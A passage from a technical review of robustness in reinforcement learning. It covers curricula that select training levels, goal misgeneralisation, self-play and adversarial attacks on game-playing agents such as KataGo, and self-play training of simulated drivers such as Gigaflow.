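For robot navigation, the team drew 5,000 levels and kept 100. Suppose one kind of level turns up once in a thousand draws and the agent solves it about half the time. The 5,000 would include about five such levels, and because levels solved about half the time score highly, all five should be among the 100 kept. They would then make up 5 per cent of training, compared with 0.1 per cent under random sampling.

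Rutherford and colleagues also changed how agents are tested. Hand-designed mazes are an arbitrary choice, so they drew 10,000 random solvable levels and had each agent play every level ten times. They then reran each agent on the levels where it had done worst to get an unbiased average. On these levels, SFL beat the other methods in single-robot navigation and in mazes. It also beat domain randomisation and level replay in a third domain with varied rules and goals.

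Over all 10,000 levels, however, the methods scored about the same and solved the vast majority. Selecting levels therefore improved the worst cases much more than the average. This is useful to anyone who needs worst-case robustness, but a comparison of average scores could miss the benefit altogether. When the team halved the number of walls allowed in the mazes, domain randomisation did about as well as the other methods even on the worst levels.

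The comparison was reasonably fair. The team first tuned PPO for domain randomisation, then gave every method the same settings. In navigation, it also used more runs to tune the older methods than its own. In two of the four domains, it gave SFL fewer updates to make up for the extra levels SFL plays.

*No Regrets* does not refute the theory behind regret. It also tests scoring levels by failure rate, 1 − s, while sampling only solvable levels, which comes close to true regret. This did about as well as SFL in single-robot navigation, but it did badly when unsolvable levels were included, because they scored highest. Learnability does not require knowing which levels are solvable, but it works only in deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. It also requires playing thousands of extra levels, which is quick only with a fast simulator.

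### Work since 2024

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with *No Regrets*, addresses the equilibrium condition. It reformulates the game between the agent and the adversary so that training provably converges, and its method beat earlier ones in two of three environments. The policy's side of the problem is still not convex, so training could converge to a suboptimal policy.

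Other papers have kept regret and tried to estimate it more accurately, including *TRACED* (2025) and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead.

*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (October 2026), a benchmark on four-legged robots, has mixed results. On one measure, the better of two forms of domain randomisation averaged 11.8, and the other, which used easy settings, averaged 8.0. Among the methods that select environments, robust level replay averaged 10.2, PAIRED 14.9, SFL 15.4 and ACCEL 17.1. Selecting environments can therefore help, but some methods do worse than a well-chosen random distribution, and the result of a comparison can depend on which random distribution the researchers use.

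### Regret and goal misgeneralisation

An agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end can play skilfully but learn the wrong goal, heading for the end of the level instead of the coin. If random sampling rarely places the coin elsewhere, the levels that reveal this mistake barely affect the agent's average return. Its regret in each of those levels can still be large, so an adversary that maximises regret should keep choosing them until the policy changes.

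Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this for policies that can see the whole level. If such a policy's maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return is within ε of the best under every distribution of levels in that family, including one that contains only revealing levels.

The team then ran robust level replay and ACCEL in the three grid worlds where it had tested domain randomisation. In the world where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with every regret-based method behaved as intended when 1 per cent of levels were revealing, and some methods needed even fewer. Domain randomisation needed about 10 per cent. In most cases the regret-based methods picked revealing levels far more often than the random generator produced them.

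The results depended on how regret was estimated. The team tried a practical estimate, which takes the highest return so far on a level as the best possible, and an exact one from a program that solved each maze. With the exact estimate, ACCEL was highly robust in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. With the practical estimate, it did worse than domain randomisation in the world of keys and chests. The revealing levels there had few chests, so agents seldom scored well in them by luck. The estimate therefore put the best possible score too low, and the adversary neglected those levels.

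If the generator never produces a level that reveals the failure, replay cannot select one. ACCEL can still prevent the failure, but only if its random edits can create such levels. The theorem makes minimax regret look like a promising remedy, but the experiments are small and an exact estimate of regret will rarely be available outside grid worlds.

### A new algorithm or better data

By the definition in the first section, most of these methods count as better choices of data. Jiang and colleagues say that their methods only change the order in which the agent visits levels. *DiscoGen* (2026) describes SFL as PPO with an extra stage that samples and scores levels. In the same framework, domain randomisation is the case where every level gets the same score. PAIRED and the force-applying adversary add networks, but each network learns by an ordinary rule. The imitation added to PAIRED in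 2023 is an exception because it changes what the agents learn from.

But these methods go beyond what the argument originally proposed. The second premise requires a fixed distribution that yields a policy that does well in every world, and in the example of the steady and risky policies there is none. A defender can amend the premise to say that a program must keep choosing the levels as the agent learns. With SFL this change is small, because the extra program is short and PPO is unchanged. However, researchers took several years to find a selection rule that reliably beat random sampling even in the worst cases, and that rule works only for tasks with a clear success or failure. The claim that robustness needs only randomisation and more experience is therefore too strong.

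These methods all still need coverage. Jiang and colleagues note that replay depends entirely on the levels its generator proposes. Rutherford and colleagues add that when the space of levels is very large, random generation may rarely produce a valid one, which leaves a filter almost nothing to choose from.

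## Self-play in competitive games

SFL has to play thousands of random levels to find the few that an agent solves about half the time. In a competitive game, an agent can get practice at that difficulty by playing a copy of itself. Two identical players each win about half their games, and the copy improves when the agent does.

### An opponent of the right strength

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain the benefit with the formula behind chess ratings. If f is a player's rating, the probability that player v beats player w is

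P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))),

where α sets the scale. The slope of this curve is α × P × (1 − P), which is SFL's learnability score multiplied by a constant. Against an equal opponent the slope is 0.25α. Against an opponent the learner beats 99 times in 100, it is about 0.01α, so the same small improvement changes the results 25 times less and PPO has far less to learn from. The slope is just as flat against an opponent who wins 99 times in 100. Self-play keeps the learner on the steepest part of the curve.

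Bansal and colleagues tested whether the early rewards for standing and moving explained how their simulated wrestlers learned to tackle and duck in an almost empty arena. They trained other agents that kept receiving those rewards throughout training. The agents whose early rewards had been phased out clearly beat them at both sumo and the penalty shoot-out. The agents that kept the rewards had learned to collect the easy ones, so in sumo they stood near the centre of the ring, and in the shoot-out the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it.

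Bansal and colleagues also measured how well the sumo skills carried over to staying upright in wind. In the mildest wind, the wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95, so the wrestler still did better, but by a smaller margin.

### Which copies to play against

Bansal and colleagues found that older copies make better opponents than the newest one alone, then tested how far back to go. For each body type, they trained four sumo agents, each against opponents from a different part of the training history, and then matched the four against one another. The table gives each agent's average win rate. Draws count as neither wins nor losses.

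| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid body | Four-legged body |
|---|---|---|
| Newest copy only | 25% | 34% |
| Newest fifth of the history | 40% | 36% |
| Newest half | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history | 35% | 50% |

The best choice depended on the agent's body. The team suggests this is because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, so its opponent learns nothing, while an untrained four-legged agent is still hard to push out of a small ring.

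Agents trained by self-play still needed a randomised physical environment. In the penalty shoot-out, kickers trained with the ball always in one place learned to kick only from there. When the ball and both players were placed at random from the start of training, the kickers did not learn to kick at all. The team solved this by starting with little randomness and adding more during training, much as OpenAI later did with automatic domain randomisation.

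Agents that trained against one opponent for a long time also overfitted to that opponent. They did well against it but badly against agents from other training runs, and their win rates swung up and down as each side adapted to the other's latest behaviour. To counter this, the team trained three policies together and picked each one's opponent at random from past and present versions of all three. The best humanoid from such a group clearly beat the best of three humanoids trained separately. Group training made little difference for the four-legged body.

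### What an equilibrium promises

Self-play has a stronger theoretical appeal in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Let u(π, π′) be the average result of policy π against policy π′, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, with the players taking each side equally often. The exploitability of π is the most that any opponent can win from it:

E(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π).

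This is the worst-case standard from the section on robustness, applied to opponents instead of friction values. A policy with zero exploitability is an equilibrium policy, and no opponent can beat it on average, however much they prepare. Every finite game of this kind has such a policy, although it may have to choose some moves at random.

If self-play reliably found such a policy, the third premise would deliver worst-case robustness to opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, where both players see the whole position. In games with hidden information, such as poker, it can cycle without converging and produce policies that are easy to exploit. The guarantee also doesn't cover games in which players must coordinate, which the next section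 discusses.

Even in chess or Go, the proofs concern idealised versions of self-play. In practice, training makes small changes to a network's behaviour and tests them against opponents that behave similarly. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the method assumes transitivity, meaning that if each new agent beats the one before, it also beats all the earlier ones, but this does not hold in every game.

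### Rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always throws rock loses every time to paper. Suppose each new agent is the best response to the last.

1. The first agent throws rock.
2. The second throws paper, which beats rock.
3. The third throws scissors, which beats paper.
4. The fourth throws rock, which beats scissors, and the sequence starts again.

If self-play in rock-paper-scissors produces agents that play rock, then paper, then scissors, each agent beats its predecessor, but scissors loses to rock, the agent from two steps earlier. A chart of wins against the previous version would suggest constant progress, even though every agent has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

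The average of the three agents is a player that throws each shape a third of the time. Against any opponent it wins, draws and loses equally often, so its exploitability is 0. A player has to mix all the stages of the cycle to use this strategy.

Averaging the cycle works here only because the game is symmetric. If a win with rock counts double, the best responses still cycle in the same order, and the average still plays each move a third of the time. But an opponent who always throws rock now wins 2 points a third of the time and loses 1 point a third of the time, an average gain of a third of a point per game. The unexploitable mix is a quarter rock, a half paper and a quarter scissors.

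Fictitious play, a method from 1951, corrects this by making each new agent the best response to the average of all earlier agents, not just to the latest one. The table shows this method in the ordinary game, where the player switches throws if two would do equally well.

| Round | Newest throw | Rock, paper, scissors so far | Exploitability of newest agent | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
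| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 9 | Rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1 | 1/9 |

In rock-paper-scissors self-play, the newest agent never improves, but after n rounds an opponent can win at most 1/n per game from the average of the agents. The average also approaches an equilibrium in other two-player zero-sum games, including the version of rock-paper-scissors where rock counts double.

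Bansal and colleagues drew opponents from the learner's whole history, which gives it the same task as fictitious play. But they then used the newest policy, whereas fictitious play's guarantee applies to the average of the policies. To benefit from the guarantee, engineers must either pick a past copy at random for each game or train another network to imitate the average. Neural Fictitious Self-Play trains such a network, and *RoboStriker* (2026) applies this method to boxing between humanoid robots. The boxers first learn a compact set of movements and then compete by choosing among them, which keeps the strategic problem small.

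### Populations and leagues

Mixtures other than the average of past agents are also worth training against. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) sets out a general scheme for this called policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

1. Keep a population of policies and play them against one another to fill in a table of results.
2. From the table, choose a probability for each policy.
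3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities, and add it to the population.

Always choosing the newest policy as the opponent leads to the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Choosing among all the policies with equal probability gives fictitious play. A third option is to use the probabilities from the equilibrium of the payoff table. Step 3 can use PPO unchanged, so PSRO does not count as a new algorithm by the definition in the first section.

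Balduzzi and colleagues tested such populations on two games in which players divide limited resources between several contests and every division loses to some other. Training against equally weighted mixtures of opponents worked about as well as training against equilibrium mixtures, and both equilibrium-based methods tested greatly outperformed ordinary self-play. The games are small and built around cycles, so the result shows that populations help where cycles dominate, but not how much cycles matter in other games.

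DeepMind's AlphaStar applied self-play on a large scale to StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes how AlphaStar trained in a league that periodically freezes a copy of each agent and keeps it as an opponent.

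- Main agents play against themselves and all the frozen copies, and meet the copies that beat them more often.
- Main exploiters play only against the main agents, looking for weaknesses.
- League exploiters play against all the frozen copies, looking for weaknesses the whole league shares.

An exploiter doesn't have to be a good player. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the main agent plays rock too often, an exploiter learns to play paper, and its frozen copy keeps beating rock for the rest of training. However, AlphaStar is poor evidence of what self-play can achieve alone, because all its agents began by imitating human games, unlike OpenAI Five, and exploiters could return to that starting point whenever they added a copy to the league.

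### Attacking the wrestlers

An attacker's success against an agent gives a lower bound on how exploitable that agent is. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. They froze one agent, the victim, and used PPO to train an attacker against it, rewarding the attacker only for winning. The attacker could observe the victim's behaviour but not the inside of its network. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the 680 million to 1.36 billion steps used to train the victims. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

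In one contest, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The normal blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games, while an attacker playing as the blocker stopped it in 86 per cent. The attacker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The runner's unfamiliarity with an opponent lying down does not by itself explain the attacker's wins. Gleave and colleagues tested a limp opponent and one that moved at random, and both won less than 1 per cent of games. They then fixed the runner's view of its opponent at a typical starting position, so that it could not see its opponent move. This blind runner beat the attacker in 99 per cent of games but lost to the normal blocker in 78 per cent. The attacker's wins therefore depended on the runner seeing its movements, although seeing an opponent's movements helped the runner against normal opponents.

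The attacks did not always work. In humanoid sumo, a player that falls loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88 per cent of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. Against two others, the attacker won 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than the best ordinary opponents did. It did much worse in four-legged sumo. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the smaller body, whose joint positions let the attacker manipulate 15 numbers in the victim's observations, compared with 24 for the humanoid.

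Further training against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner forgot how to deal with normal blockers. Mixing both kinds of opponent mostly prevented this. A new attacker then beat each of the retrained runners at least as often as the old one had beaten the original. It could no longer confuse them from a distance and had to trip them up by lying in their way, so the defence had at least closed off one kind of attack.

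### Beating a superhuman Go program

These wrestlers were clumsy, and better players might not have had the same weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go is a game of perfect information, the kind of game in which self-play has the strongest theoretical support.

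KataGo learns from games against itself, but not with PPO. One part of its network proposes moves and another estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses both to search through possible continuations, and the network is then trained to predict the move the search chose and the result of the game. The length of a search is measured in visits, the number of positions examined. The attacker used a similar method, but it played against a frozen KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

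The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the attacker then had more points under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after 20.4 GPU-days of training (a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day), or 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The exploit depended on the scoring rules, and after a simple ban on early passing the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

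The team then trained a new attacker against the patched program. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, where the team judged it much stronger than any human. By the formula above, KataGo's exploitability at that setting was at least 0.95 out of 1. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

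The attack took 2,223 GPU-days, which was 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo according to Wang and colleagues, or 10 per cent according to a later estimate. Anyone could match KataGo by repeating its training, so an attack is efficient only if it takes much less compute than that, as this one did. The attacker is not a good Go player. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat it, so amateurs, KataGo and the attacker form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors.

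That contradicts a hopeful view of real games. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) divides games into a part where players can be ranked and a part made of cycles. Wang and colleagues read it as arguing that in games like Go, the cycles fade as skill increases. If so, they should have caused little trouble for a program far above human level.

Two other superhuman programs shared KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, although any amateur would expect to win none. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

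### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. After five months of this training, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers. One of the other two was nine rounds of alternating training, in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. The table gives each attacker's win rate and its training compute as a share of the victim's.

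| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker wins | Attack compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
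| After nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Freshly trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. All the other attacks in the table use some form of the ring. These variants look much alike to a human, and an amateur can defend against any of them by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

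The compute shares for the retrained attacks include the compute used to train the earlier attackers from which they started. Without it, the attack on the May 2024 network took only about 290 GPU-days, less than 1 per cent of the network's own total. An attacker can therefore keep pace with KataGo's updates using fairly little compute.

The nine-round defence also weakened ordinary play somewhat. The undefended 2022 network won 66 per cent of its games against the defended one when both had 4,096 visits. The transformer result is harder to interpret, because Tseng and colleagues trained their program for 563 GPU-days and the attack took more compute than that. The result does show that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against the transformer without retraining.

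*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two kinds of network and cut the cyclic attacker's success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. It leaves tests against other attacks to future work. Judging by the results in the table, a defence that works against an old attacker may not work against a new one.

### Strength against familiar opponents

In self-play, the learner trains against copies of itself. Failing against a strategy that no copy tries therefore barely lowers its average return, just as failing under a rare condition does in domain randomisation.

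In domain randomisation, engineers choose the range of friction and can widen it, but in self-play the policy determines which positions occur. As it improves, it stops reaching the strange positions that only a weak player would create. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing a single opponent with the same strength and the same way of reasoning discourages exploration. KataGo may have learned a way of judging whether groups are safe that works in all its own games but fails on rings, an error that playing against copies of itself could not correct.

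Self-play therefore supplies opponents of the right difficulty but not all the opponents that matter. It did make the wrestlers robust to opponents that were merely odd, since limp and random blockers hardly ever won. That may be most of the robustness a robot needs to cope with clumsy people. A system that somebody gains from defeating needs more, because an attacker will search for rare failures.

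### Replies from the defenders of self-play

KataGo's weaknesses become harder to exploit when it searches longer. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the attackers' own website, reports that the fresh attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. However, the attack on the May 2024 version still won more than half its games at 65,536 visits. A game player may have time for a longer search, but a robot catching a falling object does not.

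Continued adversarial training is the response closest to this report's argument, because it changes the training data but keeps the learning rule. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one attack took little computing power, and suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might teach a program to resist them all. In their nine rounds of training, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so faster ways of generating attacks would help most. Wang and colleagues think that enough of this training could make KataGo impractical to exploit. Results up to 2024 don't yet support this, since attackers kept succeeding with a small share of the victim's computing power.

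Other defenders blame the lack of variety among the opponents, and recommend training against populations and leagues of opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that selects opponents and environments together, so that an agent practises against each opponent in the environments where that opponent causes it the most trouble. Wang and colleagues consider population methods promising, as do Tseng and colleagues, but neither team tested whether a program trained that way resists a new attacker.

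*When Actions Disappear* (2026) let an adversary remove some of an agent's legal moves in small card games. It found that agents trained with several algorithms were brittle, including those trained with Neural Fictitious Self-Play, an alternative to ordinary self-play. In Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, a targeted adversary did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a version with 50 states and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Longer training did not help the agents recover. An adversary that can remove moves is more powerful than an opponent that must play by the rules, so these results do not show that such agents would also be vulnerable to an attack like the one on KataGo.

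## Self-play among drivers, and the conventions people follow

Self-play can guarantee an unexploitable policy only where one player's gain is the other's loss. But two drivers who meet at a junction both want to get home without crashing. They have to settle who goes first, and either order works as long as both drivers choose the same one.

### Why copies agree with each other and not with strangers

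In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium an agent learns. If there are several, the two players can follow different ones and neither can do better by changing strategy.

Coordination games lack this property. If everyone keeps left, nobody gains by moving to the right alone, so keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is keeping right. A driver who has learned to keep left will meet an oncoming driver who has learned to keep right head-on. A convention is a choice like this, which works only because other people make it too.

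Nothing in particular steers self-play towards the convention that people use. The partner is the same network, so it shares any habit the network happens to form early in training, and PPO reinforces the habit because it works.

Hu and colleagues (2020), who proposed a training method called other-play, illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, both receive a reward of 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers at random. The agent then scores 1 every time with a copy of itself, but averages 0.11 with agents from separate training runs, because they match only one time in nine. Two strangers who both pulled the tenth lever would get 0.9.

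Other-play finds that lever by shuffling the labels of the equivalent levers between the two players during training. A label such as "lever four" then means nothing to the partner, so the two can agree only on the lever that differs from the rest.

Carroll and colleagues (2019) found the same weakness in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained by self-play scored well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents trained with a model of human play, fitted to recorded games, did better with people.

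Driving is harder to classify than either game because drivers both cooperate and compete for space. It also has written rules, which engineers can put into the map or the reward. The experiments below differ mainly in how they handle unwritten conventions.

### One network, many kinds of driver

Apple built the Gigaflow simulator to train drivers by self-play. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues started from eight synthetic maps with a total of 136 km of lanes, and stretched, sheared and mirrored them into 128 variants. In each simulated world, between 1 and 150 road users start at random places and head for random destinations. They range in size from a pedestrian to a vehicle 7 metres long. Each one observes the lanes, road edges and stop lines, and the position, size and speed of up to 20 neighbours, but not their destinations.

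One network controls all of them, and PPO trains it. What stops the traffic from being 150 copies of a single driver is reward conditioning. At the start of an episode, the program draws a list of weights c for each agent, and the agent's return becomes

R(τ; c) = c₁r₁(τ) + c₂r₂(τ) + … ,

where each r measures one thing about the drive, such as collisions, harsh braking or running a red light. The network receives the agent's own weights as an input. The weights of every other agent are hidden from it.

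The weights vary enough to produce very different drivers. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a waypoint and a penalty of c + 0.1 × speed for a collision, with speed in metres per second and c drawn uniformly from 0 to 3. At 10 metres per second, the collision penalty ranges from 1 for the most careless agent, the same size as the reward for one waypoint, to 4 for the most careful. Other weights set the penalties for leaving the lane, reversing or accelerating sharply. The resulting drivers include cautious ones, some that run red lights, and a few that will drive against the traffic.

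Showing each agent its own weights is essential to this. If the network could not see them, it would have to use one policy for every draw, and the average return of that policy would be

E over c of R(τ; c) = E[c₁] r₁(τ) + E[c₂] r₂(τ) + … ,

which is just the return under a single fixed set of average weights. (This holds for the weights that multiply a term, though a few of Gigaflow's random numbers enter in other ways, such as how close a car must get to a waypoint.) Random rewards that the network can't see would therefore produce one style of driving.

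To one agent, the other agents' reward weights are a hidden setting of the environment, like the friction of a block in a robot's hand. Reward conditioning is in effect domain randomisation applied to the other drivers, and PPO runs on it unchanged. An agent will also often have a careless driver nearby. If a careless driver is one whose collision weight is in the lowest tenth of the range, the chance that at least one of 20 neighbours is careless is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Gigaflow's network has no memory, so it cannot infer a neighbour's weights from its past behaviour and has to drive in a way that is safe whatever those weights are.

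The team also added worse drivers. Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at arbitrary moments. The team randomised the timing of traffic lights and switched them off in a fifth of episodes.

The mirrored maps probably help agents drive on the correct side of the road. Traffic in a mirrored town keeps to the other side, so a habit of keeping right is useless in half of such worlds, and the network has to read the lane direction instead. This resembles the shuffled levers. However, the engineers supplied the rule about which side to drive on, since the map gives each lane's direction and the reward penalises driving against it. The agents only had to learn to obey that rule through self-play.

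### What Gigaflow's tests involved

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on three public benchmarks without further training. CARLA is a simulator with hand-designed hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road, along routes of 1 to 3 km. nuPlan and Waymax replay short scenes that begin from recordings of real traffic. The earlier CARLA results in the table come from the Apple team's own reruns.

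| Test | Best earlier driver | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes, driving score out of 100 | 90 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 92 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 83 | 92 |
| nuPlan Val14, score out of 100 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax, scenes with a collision | 4.59% | 0.43% |

Gigaflow's single policy beat all the earlier drivers, each of which was trained or designed for one benchmark. The team watched recordings of the remaining collisions and judged most of them unavoidable. It attributed five of the 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes to its own driver. In more than 40 per cent of the 187, the car was already touching something, usually a pedestrian, when the scene began.

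The paper describes these tests as driving among human drivers, which is generous. Human beings supplied the starting positions. Once a scene begins, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls the other cars in nuPlan and Waymax. It sets a car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²],

where a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ the speed it wants, s the gap to the car in front and s* the gap it considers safe. An IDM car speeds up on an open road and slows down as the gap closes. It keeps to the middle of its lane in nuPlan and to a recorded driver's path in Waymax, and it doesn't negotiate. The team blamed 55.6 per cent of the Waymax collisions on these cars, which sometimes swerved straight into Gigaflow's. Gigaflow had never met such cars in training, and coping with them is real evidence that its policy works with partners other than its copies.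 Whether it copes with people is a separate question.

The nuPlan result is also easier to achieve than it looks. The Predictive Driver Model (PDM), a rule-based planner, tries 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds and picks the one that scores best. It can't change lanes, yet it scores 92.1 on the same test, 1.7 points behind Gigaflow.

Gigaflow's best-known result is that its drivers averaged 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. The team compares this with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States. But every driver in that test was a copy of the same network, set to drive safely. The team also removed the noise from the cars' movements, used regular traffic lights, made each car treat vehicles as slightly larger than they were, and let the drivers make decisions 15 times a second, up from about three in training. The figure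 measures how well copies of the network coordinate under favourable conditions. Nobody has shown that the policy would do as well in traffic with drivers that weren't copies of it.

The team also measured how closely the policy resembled human drivers, using the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge (WOSAC). This test lets a policy control the traffic in a recorded scene and scores how probable the real outcome was, given the policy's behaviour. Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best methods trained on human data and 0.72 for recorded human driving. The range is narrow, since a policy in which nobody moves scores 0.50. On speed alone, Gigaflow scored 0.26 and the recordings 0.56. It avoids crashes much as people do, but doesn't drive at the speeds they choose.

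All of this work took place in simulation, and the policies received exact positions instead of camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that no one can make claims about physical driving until someone transfers such a policy to a real car.

### Self-play without varied partners

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) studies what happens when test traffic behaves differently from training traffic. Its benchmark, BehaviorBench, has 1,000 crowded scenes from Waymo's recordings, chosen for crossing paths, near misses and awkward turns, and another 1,000 picked at random. A planner drives one car through each scene, and the researchers can change the program that drives the others.

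A planner was trained by ordinary self-play with PPO and no reward conditioning for 10¹¹ agent steps. Its reward covered only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. It caused almost no collisions among its own copies at any stage of training, but about ten times as many among IDM cars. The rate among IDM cars fluctuated during training without steadily improving, so extra training was making the planner better at driving with its copies but not with unfamiliar drivers. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap.

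The table shows three planners' scores on the crowded scenes. A planner gets 0 for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. Otherwise, it gets up to 100 for smooth, well-aligned driving. The hybrid uses PDM's rules by default and switches to the self-play policy when none of PDM's options is acceptable.

| Who drives the other cars | Self-play planner | PDM (rules) | Hybrid |
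|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play planner | 59.5 | 29.1 | 59.4 |
| IDM cars | 46.7 | 24.0 | 48.5 |
| A model trained to imitate people | 48.5 | 30.4 | 54.1 |
| Recorded human paths, replayed | 38.8 | 20.6 | 41.7 |
| Reward-conditioned drivers, aggressive | 58.4 | 34.0 | 64.0 |
| Reward-conditioned drivers, cautious | 44.3 | 16.5 | 47.6 |

The self-play planner loses 22 per cent of its score when IDM cars replace its copies, and 35 per cent when replayed recordings do. Those losses overstate how much it has adapted to its copies, because PDM, which never trained against other agents, loses 17 and 29 per cent under the same changes. Most of the drop therefore comes from traffic that is harder for any planner, since IDM cars don't make room for others and recordings don't react at all. The rise in collision rates is better evidence of overfitting, although some of it may also come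 from the harder traffic.

Both planners did worse among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones, partly because hesitant cars block the road. When the reward-conditioned policies drove the test car, the cautious version collided slightly more often than the version with intermediate reward weights. Timid driving, like reckless driving, can conflict with what other people expect.

Distelzweig and colleagues credit reward conditioning with closing the gap, and call Gigaflow's version highly effective. They also name two drawbacks. It requires a very large amount of training, and it creates the new design problem of choosing the ranges from which the weights are drawn. Their evidence that reward conditioning closes the gap is Gigaflow's results. The main comparison in BehaviorBench uses reward-conditioned drivers as traffic, but none of the planners it ranks was trained with reward conditioning.

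Comparing the two projects on nuPlan does not settle the matter either. On Val14, driving among IDM cars, the self-play planner scored 67.2 and Gigaflow 93.8. But much of the difference comes from comfort, where the planner scored 39 and Gigaflow 96, and the planner's reward did not include comfort. Gigaflow's drivers also had about 30 times as much experience, with 9,500 years of driving against roughly 320 for BehaviorBench (10¹¹ steps of a tenth of a second). The flat collision rate suggests that more of the same training would not have helped, but it doesn't show what would happen at Gigaflow's scale.

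### A copy of the method in Tartu

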